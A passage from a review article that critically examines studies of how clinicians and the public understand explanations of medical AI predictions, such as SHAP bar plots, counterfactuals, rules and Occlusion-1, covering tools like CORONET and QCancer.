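can largely check without users. When the researchers tried it on heat maps of synthetic mammograms, they evaluated those three criteria but not usefulness.

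## Clinicians' understanding of AI output for eye scans and COVID-19 risk

Ud Din and colleagues base their warning about self-reports on two studies, one of which is a set of interviews about AI analyses of eye scans. Two of its researchers, Oskar Wysocki and Dónal Landers, had earlier studied a COVID-19 risk calculator that displays a SHAP bar plot. The COVID-19 study is more useful for comparing how well participants thought they understood the tool with how well they performed, because they rated their understanding and also decided what to do with patients for whom the tool was wrong.

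### Eye scans for side effects of cancer drugs

Some new cancer drugs damage the eye and, in the worst case, cause blindness. Doctors can look for damage with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to make cross-sectional pictures of the retina. But patients often see an eye specialist only once their symptoms are advanced, according to the registration of the University of Manchester's *A-EYE* project. The project aims to collect scans from 350 patients and develop an AI system to detect such damage. Its contact, Tariq Aslam, is also the last author of the interview study, so the project and the study are probably connected.

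For *Translating the machine*, Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025) interviewed 10 ophthalmic specialists, 10 ophthalmic practitioners and 7 oncologists. One investigator conducted all 27 interviews. The clinicians first heard an introduction to basic AI concepts and some realistic clinical scenarios. They then assessed AI analyses of OCT scans by answering Likert-scale questions, which the researchers used to gauge their understanding, trust and readiness to use AI at work.

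Ud Din and colleagues describe the results in stronger terms. They write that the study covered six types of output, that actual comprehension varied significantly between them, and that clinicians often overestimated how well they understood. They also wrongly call all 27 participants ophthalmologists; at least the seven oncologists were not. Their review is inconsistent about the overestimation. In two passages they contrast clinicians' self-assessments with their actual comprehension, but in a third they describe the study simply as a report of self-assessments.

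The abstract of *Translating the machine* fits the third passage better. The only measure of understanding it mentions is Likert-scale questions, which normally capture how well people feel they understand. Although the paper's subtitle describes an assessment of clinician understanding, the findings in the abstract are mainly about trust. The abstract includes no test scores, no medians for the different outputs and no statement that anyone overestimated anything. The claim of overestimation is therefore supported only by the review, which used an AI tool to help extract data from the papers, although people checked the results.

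One finding in the abstract is slight evidence against overconfidence. Even after the introduction to AI concepts, the clinicians generally agreed that they lacked knowledge of how to work with AI and wanted more training. But a doctor can admit to knowing little about AI and still misread a particular display without noticing.

Explanations increased clinicians' trust in the AI when its output matched expert opinion. In complex cases where the AI was wrong, experienced clinicians rightly trusted it less after seeing the explanations, but less experienced clinicians gave mixed responses. This is worrying because the tool is meant to make up for a shortage of eye specialists, and the people who would rely on it most are probably the most likely to be misled by its errors.

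It is harder to say what the experienced clinicians understood, because they could have spotted a wrong output from the scan alone. The explanation may have helped by showing that the AI had responded to the wrong part of the scan, or it may just have given them more to disagree with. The same doubt applies to the broader pattern in the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. More experienced clinicians trusted AI less as a group, but individual clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

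Using a single interviewer keeps the questions fairly consistent. However, any habit of the interviewer's, such as explaining one type of output more clearly than another, affects all 27 interviews and cannot be separated from the effect of the output itself. Clinicians who give their ratings aloud to a member of the research team may also be reluctant to call the team's displays confusing.

The groups were also small. Wysocki and colleagues compared them with the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the ratings and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Pairing each of the 10 ophthalmic specialists with each of the 7 oncologists gives 70 pairs. Leaving ties aside, one group would need the higher rating in at least 56 pairs (80%) for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

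False positives are also possible. If there were six types of output and the researchers compared all three pairs of groups on each, a single question would involve 18 tests. At the 5% level, about one of these would be significant by chance. The difference between experienced and less experienced clinicians is worth testing in a larger study, but there were too few interviews to rank six displays by how well clinicians understand them.

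### COVID-19 risk in patients with cancer

The earlier study was about CORONET, an online tool that helps staff decide whether to admit a cancer patient who has COVID-19. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested it with 23 people who treated such patients. Eighteen were doctors, from first-year trainees to consultants, and most of the others were nurses.

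CORONET gives each patient a score from 0 to 3. The scale is based on earlier patients' outcomes: 0 for those sent home, 1 for those admitted, 2 for those who also needed oxygen, and 3 for those who needed oxygen and died. The tool recommends discharge for scores below 1.0 and admission for scores above it. A score over 2.3 suggests a high risk of severe illness. CORONET's model combines more than 100 decision trees.

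The basic output is the recommendation, with the score marked on a colour bar. The explanation adds two charts. The first is a scatter plot of all the patients used to build the model, with a star for the current patient and colours for the others' outcomes. It shows that the model makes mistakes, since several patients who died had scores below the admission threshold. The second is a SHAP bar plot for the current patient, with colours for admission and discharge. Designers and oncologists chose its layout together after considering several alternatives.

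Participants reviewed ten invented patients in an online questionnaire. For the first five they saw only the recommendation and score, and for the other five they also saw the explanation. After each set of five, they rated the same statements about the tool from 1 to 7. Everyone saw the patients in the same order, so any change between the two rounds could also come from practice, fatigue or differences between the patients. The bar plot and scatter plot always appeared together, so their effects can't be separated.

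Eighteen of the 23 participants said the bar plot was easy to interpret. Its median rating was 5, not significantly different from the simple colour bar's median of 6. Fifteen participants also said the bar plot convinced them to accept or reject the recommendation, but the explanation as a whole barely changed what they thought of the tool.

| Statement, in short | Median, score only | Median, with explanation | Rating rose | Rating fell |
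|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the output | 5 | 5 | 34% | 23% |
| It helps me make safe decisions | 5 | 5 | 26% | 26% |
| I felt reassured when it agreed with me | 5 | 5 | 22% | 35% |
| It helps when I am less confident | 4 | 5 | 52% | 22% |
| I understand when and why it may be wrong | 5 | 5 | 26% | 17% |

None of these changes was statistically significant, though the change in help with uncertain cases came close (p = 0.056). With 23 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The medians were steady, but the last two columns show that individual responses moved a good deal in both directions. The researchers suggest that some participants found the extra charts too much to take in, or had expected a different kind of explanation.

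Wysocki and colleagues counted the second, third and fourth statements as measures of trust, although none of them contains the word "trust". Their measures of understanding are weaker. Besides the last statement in the table, they used one about being surprised when the tool disagreed and one about keeping full confidence in one's original decision. A clinician could agree or disagree with either of these two without knowing anything about how CORONET works.

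Finding the charts easy to read made no detectable difference to whether participants came to feel they understood the tool's errors better. But participants whose rating for understanding the errors went up also tended to become more reassured when the tool agreed with them (a correlation of 0.76, and the only one between changes in ratings that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons). They may have learned when to rely on CORONET, or both ratings may reflect a general liking for the tool, which went up or down after the second round. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

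The researchers conclude that explanations did not improve "critical understanding", which they describe as the ability to detect an error in the model, for 57% of participants. But 57% is the share of participants whose rating of the last statement stayed the same. The rating fell for another 17%, which is not necessarily a bad result. Some of them may have looked at the bars and realised that they knew less about the tool than they had thought, in which case their second rating would be more accurate.

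### When the COVID-19 tool was wrong

Two of the ten patient cases tested whether participants could detect an error. CORONET recommended discharge for both patients because it assesses only how severe the COVID-19 is, but both needed a hospital bed because of their cancer treatment. Daniel, in the first set, had received chemotherapy for lymphoma three days earlier. His kidneys were failing and he had tumour lysis syndrome, in which dying cancer cells release their contents into the blood. Christine, in the second set, had also recently had chemotherapy.

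Fifteen of the 23 participants sent Daniel home, and 11 sent Christine home. When the tool was right, by contrast, participants made the correct decision about 87% of the time. Wysocki and colleagues conclude that participants over-relied on the tool, and they are probably right, since they wrote the ten cases to be similarly difficult. But no participant judged Daniel or Christine without CORONET's advice, and some of the general practitioners and junior staff might have missed the danger on their own.

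After the first five patients, the median answer to the statement about understanding when and why CORONET may be wrong was 5, or "slightly agree". At least 12 of the 23 participants must therefore have agreed with it, and 15 had just followed the wrong advice about Daniel. Those groups add up to 27, four more than the number of participants, so at least four people did both. The true number could be much higher, but the published figures don't link each person's rating to their decision. Someone can know that a tool has weaknesses and still miss an error, so agreeing with the statement doesn't guarantee catching the kind of error it describes.

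The bar plot was poorly suited to exposing this error because it shows only the features the model uses, and Christine's chemotherapy was not one of them. A clinician could read every bar correctly without noticing that chemotherapy was missing and concluding that the recommendation didn't cover the main danger to her. At least one participant noticed the gap, and suggested afterwards that the tool should take active chemotherapy into account.

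Eleven people followed the wrong advice when they had the explanation, compared with 15 when they didn't, but this difference is too small to credit to the charts. Even if four people switched to the right decision and nobody switched the other way, a split that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight. The two patients, Daniel and Christine, also had different complications, and participants had more practice with the tool by the time they reached Christine.

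The researchers also timed each decision. Participants who followed the tool took a median of 48 seconds with the score alone and 38 seconds with the explanation. Those who went against it took 61 and 84 seconds, although this second difference was not statistically significant. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that agreement was faster because explanations may reinforce what clinicians already believe, and that disagreement was slower because explanations may make them think harder before overruling the tool. Both interpretations are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that participants may simply have become quicker, or bored, by the second half. They had expected the questionnaire to take about 30 minutes, but half the participants finished within 16, and nine spent less than six minutes deciding on all ten patients.

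## Nurses and physicians compare bar plots, counterfactual examples and rules

The COVID-19 study compared a risk score with and without charts, so it is little help to a hospital choosing between kinds of explanation. Brown and colleagues compared three kinds by showing 39 nurses and physicians different explanations of the same alert: a counterfactual example, a rule, and an attribution display, which scores each feature's contribution to the output, as a SHAP bar plot does. The clinicians rated the attribution display highest, and Brown and colleagues advise developers to put it first, though their evidence is mostly what clinicians said they understood.

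### One alert, three explanations

The participants worked in critical care and hospital medicine at two American university health systems. Sixty-two people started the online survey and 39 finished it: 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who gave no role. They took 48 minutes on average. If some of the 23 who dropped out did so because they found the displays difficult, the remaining ratings are too favourable.

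The alerts came from the model described earlier, which predicts death or transfer to intensive care. The researchers took five real patients with a predicted risk in the 95th percentile and changed a few of their measurements, always in the direction that raises risk. A clinician on the team confirmed that the synthetic patients were realistic and looked high-risk.

Integrated Gradients produced the attribution display. It starts from a baseline record, here the median of 100 patients, and moves every value in small steps towards the patient's own, tracking how steeply the predicted risk changes with each value:

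$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(b + \alpha (x - b)\right)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Here $x_i$ is the patient's value, $b_i$ is the baseline value and $f$ is the model, while $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient's record. Suppose a patient's heart rate is 110, the baseline is 80, and the risk rises by an average of 0.2 percentage points per beat between the baseline and the patient's record. The heart rate's score is 30 × 0.2 = 6 percentage points. The scores of all the values add up to the patient's risk minus the baseline risk.

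CoMTE, the counterfactual search described earlier, substitutes measurements from other patients to bring the risk below the 95th percentile. In the paper's sample display, the counterfactual combines lower heart rate, breathing rate and delivered oxygen with higher systolic blood pressure.

The rule comes from Anchors, which looks for a short list of conditions such that, while the patient meets them, changes to other values are unlikely to bring the risk below the threshold. The sample rule requires a lactate level above 1.4 and, about five hours later, delivered oxygen above 21%, more than 20 breaths a minute and a heart rate above 92.

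All three are easy to misread. If the heart rate drops to 90, the patient no longer meets the rule, but the alert may or may not clear. The counterfactual applies to four changes made together, so it doesn't show what a lower heart rate alone would do. The attribution display is also hard to read because Brown and colleagues standardised the scores. In their example, delivered oxygen at one time point scores 4.5, which means 4.5 standard deviations above the average score, not 4.5 percentage points of risk. Standardised scores also no longer add up to the gap in risk, and since the average for a high-risk patient is above zero, a value that had no effect gets a slightly negative score. In the interviews that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, decimals, negative values and outputs that did not sum to 100% confused hospital staff. The survey had no multiple-choice questions about the displays,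 which would have shown how many participants misread each one.

### The ratings

The survey first described each type of explanation and how to interpret it. For each patient, participants studied a table of measurements and ranked the five features they thought most indicated high risk. They then saw the three explanations one at a time, in random order. After each one, they could revise their ranking, and they rated their agreement with three statements: that they understood the explanation, that it improved their understanding of how the model made predictions, and that it increased their trust in the prediction. The scale ran from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), with +1 for "I agree somewhat". A closing questionnaire asked about each type of explanation in general.

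| Average agreement | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the explanation (each patient) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Understood the explanation (closing) | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Understood the model better (each patient) | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Understood the model better (closing) | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Trusted the prediction more (each patient) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
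| Trusted the prediction more (closing) | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

Every average rating fell between neutral and "I agree somewhat". After Brown and colleagues adjusted for factors such as the order of the displays, the patient and the participant's role, attribution scored 0.23 higher than counterfactuals and 0.22 higher than rules on understanding the explanation. Both differences are statistically significant, but each is less than a quarter of a step on the scale. Attribution's leads were smaller for understanding the model (0.18 over each alternative) and for trust (0.17 and 0.21).

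In the closing questionnaire, none of these differences was significant, but the clinicians may not have changed their minds. They now gave each type one rating instead of five, so chance had more influence on the results, and attribution's adjusted lead in trust over both alternatives grew to 0.24 (p = 0.059). Rules are the exception, since clinicians now said they understood them almost as well as attribution. They may have got used to the format, or found the idea of a rule easier than some of the particular rules they had just seen.

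Participants' attitude to AI made at least as much difference to how they rated their understanding as the type of explanation did. All participants rated their trust in clinical machine-learning models at the start, and each extra point of trust was associated with an understanding rating 0.34 points higher (p = 0.047). Trusting AI doesn't help anyone read a standardised score, so the ratings probably partly reflect goodwill towards AI. But people who know more about AI might both trust it more and read the displays better. Telling these possibilities apart would require a test of comprehension.

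Nurses and physicians did not differ detectably in these ratings, but they did differ in how important they considered explanations. The physicians' average importance rating rose from 1.50 before the cases to 1.89 afterwards, while the nurses' stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians use explanations to reason about a diagnosis or treatment, whereas nurses more often follow protocols that an explanation will not change.

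### Changes to the rankings

The study's only behavioural measure is how many features changed place in a participant's ranking after an explanation. Attribution averaged 0.81 changes, rules 0.68 and counterfactuals 0.54, so many explanations left the ranking unchanged. After adjustment, attribution averaged 0.31 more changes than counterfactuals and 0.24 more than rules. Clinicians also said in the closing questionnaire that attribution had influenced them most. No other difference between explanation types remained significant in the questionnaire.

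The number of changes shows how much the display influenced a clinician, but not whether she understood it. A physician who reads the display correctly and finds the same five features she had already chosen will change nothing and score zero. So will a colleague who understands the display but thinks the model overrates oxygen. Someone who mistakes 4.5 for percentage points and moves oxygen from fifth place to first will score five, because the move also pushes each of the other four features down a place.

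Participants were also ranking signs of the patient's risk, not the inputs the model relied on, so moving a feature up the ranking because the model used it makes sense only if the model was right to use it. Brown and colleagues write that explanations can improve decision-making by highlighting important features, but their participants made no treatment decisions, and nobody checked whether the revised rankings were better than the originals.

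The attribution display also showed more features, an average of 5.6, because it included the five with the largest scores plus any others that appeared in the patient's counterfactual or rule. The counterfactuals showed 3.8 features on average, and the rules had 3.8 conditions. Dividing the rank changes by these numbers gives 0.14 per feature for both attribution and counterfactuals, and 0.18 per condition for rules. This correction is crude, since a ranking of five can change only so much, but it removes attribution's lead.

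Because of the borrowed features, participants who saw the attribution display first had already seen everything in the other two, while those who saw it last could still find something new in it. Random ordering spreads this advantage across participants but doesn't remove it. The table of measurements may have reduced all the counts, because it contained only the 13 of the model's 55 features that appeared in at least one explanation. The participants' first rankings could therefore include only features that the explanations also used.

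### Whether attribution should come first

The advice still has some support. Attribution did best on every measure during the cases, and 15 of the 24 written comments about it were positive, compared with 4 of 23 for counterfactuals and 5 of 25 for rules. The length of the display probably doesn't explain its popularity, as 30 of the 39 participants said they would rather see only the top few features. But 18 participants wanted several types together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals, the same number as included attribution. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend the other types as supplements.

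The study compared formats and software as well as types of explanation. Rules came as text, while bar plots and counterfactual examples came as graphs, and a single method with default settings represented each type. CoMTE, for instance, searched only 100 patients for replacement values, and a larger pool might have yielded simpler counterfactuals. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect such choices.

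A more serious problem for the advice is that the survey contained no false alarms. The patients were synthetic and had no real outcomes, but all five looked high-risk and the model called all five high-risk. Because extra trust counted in a display's favour, one that made clinicians more willing to believe a false alarm would have done just as well, or better. Participants in the COVID-19 study often followed the tool when it was wrong. Hospitals have reason to expect clinicians to accept an attribution display, but they can't tell from this survey whether it would help anyone catch a mistake.

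Brown and colleagues consider *Human-centered XAI* (Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues, 2021) the earlier study most similar to theirs. In that study, six Dutch paediatricians rated 12 interface designs in a printed booklet, all concerning a fictitious seven-year-old girl with signs of ADHD. One design used bars to show the evidence for and against the diagnosis, another gave rules for choosing ADHD over an alternative, and another showed the likely diagnosis if a feature had been different. These correspond to the three types of explanation in the newer study, but Schoonderwoerd and colleagues aimed to develop a library of designs rather than to find the best of the three.

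The median rating for understandability was at least 4 out of 5 for every design, although one paediatrician did not find the counterfactual design understandable. All six participants agreed that the evidence bars let them understand how the system works. Because the system was fictitious, their agreement can only mean that the bars gave them an idea of how such a system might work, and no test could have shown whether that idea was right. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues wanted first impressions at this stage and say that objective results would require people to use a system for longer. The study had six participants and one patient, and all six had agreed that the patient probably had ADHD, so it adds little support for putting attribution first.

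### Preferences and test scores for intubation displays

Researchers at the University of Manchester (Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues, 2026) built a model that uses six hours of measurements to estimate whether an intensive-care patient will need a breathing tube within the next hour. According to *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk*, a trade-press summary of their paper, 206 clinicians from an online panel answered seven multiple-choice comprehension questions and rated how useful and easy to use the displays were.

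All three displays showed SHAP values over time. One was a force plot, which shows how features raise or lower the prediction from a baseline, and another was a bar chart. The third was a grid of coloured cells that combined the patient's measurements with the SHAP values. The researchers call this grid a heat map, though it is not laid over a scan.

| Display | Correct answers | Participants who preferred it |
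|---|---|---|
| Force plot | 92% | 30% |
| Bar chart | 90% | 15% |
| Coloured grid | 76% | about 55% |

Clinicians preferred the grid and rated it easiest to use, but they understood it least well. A hospital that chose the most popular display would therefore get the one with the lowest comprehension score. Brown and colleagues' survey could not have detected this kind of mismatch, and its respondents also preferred the display that contained the most information.

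The preference may be reasonable. With a force plot or bar chart, a clinician has to find the measurements elsewhere and connect them with the SHAP values, which takes time in intensive care. The participants saw the grid only briefly, and practice might raise their scores. With only seven questions for three displays, one hard question about the grid could account for much of the gap. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the average across all displays is given as 78% but would have been 80% even if five of the seven questions had been about the grid. Since all three displays presented SHAP values, the results don't show whether attribution is easier to understand than counterfactuals or rules.

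### Confusion about a favourite display

Interviews can reveal misreadings that don't show up in ratings. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype. It uses seven blood values to predict whether a patient's heart failure is about to worsen sharply. All 15 participants saw the same patient case with a SHAP bar plot, a table of counterfactuals and an Anchors rule, with brief guidance on reading each. Twelve ranked SHAP first.

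"I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is," one cardiologist said. Several others found the axis labels and units unclear at first. Haas and colleagues report that a short explanation resolved this, and that most participants then described the plot as intuitive.

Fourteen participants said at some point that SHAP helped them understand the prediction, but seven showed confusion about SHAP, for instance over what the values mean. At least six people must have done both. Only four showed confusion about the rule, which came last in the overall ranking because most found it too simple. Six participants misread the counterfactual table, taking its three separate scenarios for one patient's results over time.

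Haas and colleagues observe that few participants asked for details about SHAP values, and they conclude that clinicians need a practical understanding more than a technical one. Clinicians don't need to know how to average over the orders in which features can be added. But people also don't ask when they think they already understand, and a bar chart looks familiar enough to give that impression. Ten participants remarked that the SHAP plot agreed with their own clinical judgment. One said they would have guessed NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. A doctor can notice this agreement and find the plot plausible without knowing what the length of a bar represents. Haas and colleagues also report a warning from *Clinicians’ Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024), another study that interviewed clinicians, that SHAP can create a false sense of understanding and reinforce what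 a doctor already believes.

### When two explanations disagree

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Their tool predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient will trigger an alarm from the hospital's early-warning score, which is based on vital signs. For each of two patients, participants saw two lists of the three main factors behind the prediction, each produced by a different explanation method. For one patient, the vital sign that set off the alarm was at the top of the first list and missing from the second. For the other patient, both lists included the vital sign responsible but ranked it differently.

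The participants were not very concerned about the disagreement as long as the prediction was accurate. Six put accurate predictions ahead of accurate explanations, and three noted that different explanations can lead to the same clinical decision. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because the staff have to find out what is wrong with the patient anyway. Using an alert this way is reasonable, but it doesn't require understanding why the model raised it.

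When participants did prefer one list, they often did so because it agreed with their own thinking. A neonatal doctor favoured one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Rahman and colleagues judge the lists in a similar way, by comparing them with the vital sign that set off the alarm. But a model that forecasts hours ahead may have relied on something else, such as an earlier change in another measurement. The list with the expected vital sign would then be plausible but unfaithful to the model.

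Two explanations of the same alert can name different factors without contradicting each other. In Brown and colleagues' sample displays, the counterfactual includes blood pressure but not lactate, and the rule includes lactate but not blood pressure. Both can be correct because the counterfactual gives one set of changes that would clear the alert, while the rule gives conditions sufficient to keep it. Differences between two lists of main factors are harder to reconcile because both lists seem to answer the same question. The lists may differ because the methods use different baselines, but a clinician who sees only the lists can't tell whether that is the reason.

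Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose patients for whom the predictions were correct, so ignoring the disagreement had no bad consequences for the participants. They call for studies in which the tool's prediction conflicts with what clinicians expect. If the tool raised a false alarm, conflicting lists might give clinicians a useful reason to look again, and a clinician who had learned to ignore such conflicts could miss the error.

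## Tests of what people take a bar plot to mean

The German interviews revealed confusion about SHAP plots, but to find out how common it is, researchers have to ask many people a question that has a right answer. Rago and colleagues showed 94 members of the public and 69 medical students explanations of a cancer risk calculator and asked them to choose the correct definition of the percentages shown. Most participants could name the most important feature, but few could identify what its percentage meant.

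### A cancer calculator explained in two ways

The calculator, QCancer, is a regression model that estimates a patient's risk of several cancers. Rago and colleagues used its estimates for cancer of the gullet or stomach, which draw on 15 features such as age, smoking and difficulty swallowing. Earlier research had given them reason to suspect that doctors found bar plots hard to understand. When British general practitioners (GPs) saw QCancer's estimates, they changed their inclination to refer a patient 26% of the time, and the changed decisions were more consistent with clinical guidelines. A follow-up study added a bar chart of how much weight each feature carried, but the GPs did not trust the calculator more or follow it more often. The researchers speculated that the chart was hard to understand.

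SHAP is complicated because it averages over every order of adding the features. Rago's team compared it with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which they expected people to understand better. Occlusion-1 changes one feature at a time to its baseline value, leaves everything else as it is, and records how far the prediction falls:

$$e_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for the patient's record $x$, and $x_{-i}$ is the same record with feature $i$ set to its baseline value. For the invented smoker with difficulty swallowing, the bars are 30 − 10 = 20 points for smoking and 30 − 6 = 24 points for difficulty swallowing.

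These bars add up to more than the 28 points above the baseline because the two features reinforce each other. Smoking alone adds 4 points and difficulty swallowing alone adds 8, and the remaining 16 appear only when a patient has both. SHAP splits those 16 points equally, which gives bars of 12 and 16. Occlusion-1 includes all 16 in each bar, because removing either feature eliminates them.

SHAP and Occlusion-1 bars therefore have to be read differently. Subtracting the smoking bar from the prediction gives the model's output without the smoking if the bar comes from Occlusion-1, but is an error if it comes from SHAP. SHAP bars divide the 28 points between the features, but Occlusion-1 bars don't, so subtracting both Occlusion-1 bars from 30% would give a risk of −14%.

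The mismatch is larger for the sample patient in the paper, a fictitious 65-year-old woman called Joyce Acorn. She smokes 20 cigarettes a day, has had indigestion for a month, has increasing difficulty swallowing and has lost her appetite. QCancer calculates her risk as 31.9%. Her Occlusion-1 explanation contains the six features below. The last column, derived by subtraction, gives the risk QCancer would calculate if that feature alone had its baseline value.

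| Feature | Joyce | Baseline | Contribution (points) | Risk at baseline value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | yes | no | 30.8 | 1.1% |
| Age | 65 | 40 | 28.7 | 3.2% |
| Indigestion | yes | no | 22.1 | 9.8% |
| Smoking | heavy | none | 17.7 | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite | yes | no | 11.3 | 20.6% |
| Body mass index | 30.6 | 25 | −2.2 | 34.1% |

The six contributions sum to about 108 points, more than three times Joyce's entire risk, so they can't be shares of it. If they were, difficulty swallowing would account for 97% of her risk and her age for another 90%. A doctor can correctly conclude that the estimate depends heavily on several features at once. Without the difficulty swallowing, Joyce's risk would fall below the 3% referral threshold, and at age 40 it would be only just above it.

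Rago and colleagues call such a list actionable because each line names a change to the input that would alter the output. These changes can be made to the input, but Joyce herself can't go back to being 40, and treating her indigestion would change her record without necessarily changing whether she has cancer.

### Choosing a definition

Each participant saw four fictitious patients, two with SHAP explanations and two with Occlusion-1 explanations. For each method, one patient's risk was above the referral threshold and the other's was below it. The SHAP explanations were always bar charts. The Occlusion-1 explanations were bar charts for half the participants and lists of sentences for the other half. Every explanation came with a note on how to interpret its percentages.

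For each patient, participants named the most important feature and rated, from 0 to 10, how well they understood the explanation and how much they trusted it. On a new page, they then chose one of four descriptions of a feature's percentage:

- How much the predicted risk changes if the feature goes back to its baseline value. (Correct for Occlusion-1.)
- A "representative importance" of the feature's value relative to the baseline, based on different combinations of the other features' values. (Correct for SHAP.)
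- The "portion of the predicted risk" that belongs to the feature.
- The "average predicted risk" among patients who share this patient's value for the feature.

Both correct answers closely paraphrase the notes that participants had just read. Participants also answered this question four times, so from the second patient onwards they knew what to look for.

The paper gives the results as odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Odds of $o$ equal a proportion of $o/(1+o)$, so the students' odds of 0.64 for Occlusion-1 mean that 0.64/1.64, or 39%, of their answers were right. Guessing among four options would get 25% right, which is odds of one to three.

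| Measure | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who named at least 3 of 4 top features correctly | 72% | 86% |
| Correct definition, SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Correct definition, Occlusion-1 | 24% | 39% |
| Felt understanding, SHAP chart (0 to 10) | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Felt understanding, Occlusion-1 chart (0 to 10) | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Felt understanding, Occlusion-1 text (0 to 10) | 6.6 | 6.7 |

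Only the students' 39% for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing (95% confidence interval about 28% to 52%). Even that score is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. With SHAP, the students did about as well as they would have by guessing.

The converted percentages are approximate because they come from a statistical model that estimates a typical participant's odds of answering correctly, which can differ from the share of right answers in the whole group. When Rago and colleagues analysed both methods together, the public seemed to do slightly better with Occlusion-1 than with SHAP, the reverse of the order in the table. Neither group showed a significant difference between the methods, so the scores are not a reason to prefer either method.

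Naming the top feature was much easier. The researchers included this task as an attention check and excluded five members of the public who answered wrongly for all four patients. The task also tests whether people can read the display, but it is undemanding. In the text version of Joyce's explanation, for example, the features appear in order of size, so participants only had to copy the first.

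The average ratings of understanding, between 5.5 and 6.8, were moderate but suggest that participants felt they had understood a fair amount. The ratings also didn't match the scores. Students rated their understanding of the SHAP charts higher than the public did, but showed no sign of knowing the definition better. Some participants may have felt they understood a chart because they could find the longest bar and recognise the symptom beside it.

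### Text and charts

Participants said they understood Occlusion-1 better than SHAP, by 0.45 points among the public and 0.58 among the students. Rago and colleagues suspect that the text format caused the difference. Their comparisons support this for the public but hardly for the students.

| Difference in felt understanding (points) | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 chart minus SHAP chart | 0.04 | 0.51 |
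| Occlusion-1 text minus SHAP chart | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Occlusion-1 text minus Occlusion-1 chart | 1.06 | −0.09 |

The last row is the only one that compares the two formats with the same content. There the public preferred text by about a point (p = 0.030), while the students rated the two formats almost equally. The case for text among the students rests on a difference in significance: the text version's lead over SHAP was significant (p = 0.008), but the chart version's lead was not (p = 0.088), though it was nearly as large. This is weak evidence that one format works and the other doesn't. Each student saw Occlusion-1 in only one format, so the direct comparison is imprecise and a moderate preference either way remains possible.

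The experiments had no text version of SHAP because Rago and colleagues could not think of a sentence that represented a SHAP value properly and was still manageable for a reader, and they considered an approximation unfair to the method. Occlusion-1 is easier to put into words because each bar corresponds to one change in the record. For example, a doctor could tell Joyce that her estimate would be 1.1% without the difficulty swallowing. A SHAP bar has no comparably simple sentence because it averages many different changes.

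The sentences participants saw were less clear than that. One was "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%", followed by the baseline value in brackets. The figure is in percentage points, but readers could naturally take it as a relative increase. They would then conclude that Joyce's risk without the symptom was about 24%, because 24.4% raised by 30.793% is 31.9%. The estimate without the symptom would be 1.1%, so a patient who found the sentence clear could be wrong by a factor of more than 20.

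Rago and colleagues combined the text and chart versions when they analysed that test, so it is unknown whether the sentences helped anyone choose the right definition. They mention an earlier study by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay users preferred visual explanations but misinterpreted them more often than text. Rago's team found the opposite preference among the public. The earlier study also suggests that a hospital would need to test how well people understand each format instead of just asking which they like.

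For trust, the regression results are safer to use than the averages. The paper describes trust in SHAP as the lowest in both groups, but reports a student average of 6.73, which would be the highest. The same number, with the same standard deviation, appears as the students' understanding rating for the text version, so it is probably a copying error. In the regressions, trust in Occlusion-1 was higher than trust in SHAP by 0.44 points among the public and 0.38 points among the students. When the two formats were analyzed separately, the difference was significant only for the text version among the public (0.46 points) and only for the chart among the students (0.57 points). Participants trusted Occlusion-1 somewhat more, but were not detectably better at saying what its percentages meant.

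Mental health specialists also rated text highly in a newer study. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts a person's risk of psychosis from interview transcripts, and asked 28 clinical experts to rate how interpretable several displays of its SHAP values were. The standard bar plot, with one bar per word of the transcript, averaged 2.18 out of 5. A plot with one bar per symptom averaged 3.71, a single key sentence from a summary of the interview averaged 4.25, and symptom bars combined with a written summary averaged 4.32.

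Most of that improvement came from replacing isolated words with symptoms while keeping the bar plot. Written summaries added only about half a point more. They also leave out the SHAP values, so readers don't have to interpret them. A language model writes the summaries and includes some surrounding context and a quotation from the interviewee, so the experts may simply have appreciated a good clinical summary. Fong and colleagues collected ratings and comments, which cannot show whether the experts knew what the symptom bars measured.

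### Whether the definition test was fair

Rago and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a definition may have been too difficult. If nearly everyone is guessing, a test can't show which of two explanations people understand better, so the tie between SHAP and Occlusion-1 is weak evidence about their relative merits. The low scores still cast doubt on whether participants understood the percentages, because they had read the definition on the previous page and only had to recognise it. The researchers also take the scores as a reason to doubt how well people understand such explanations.

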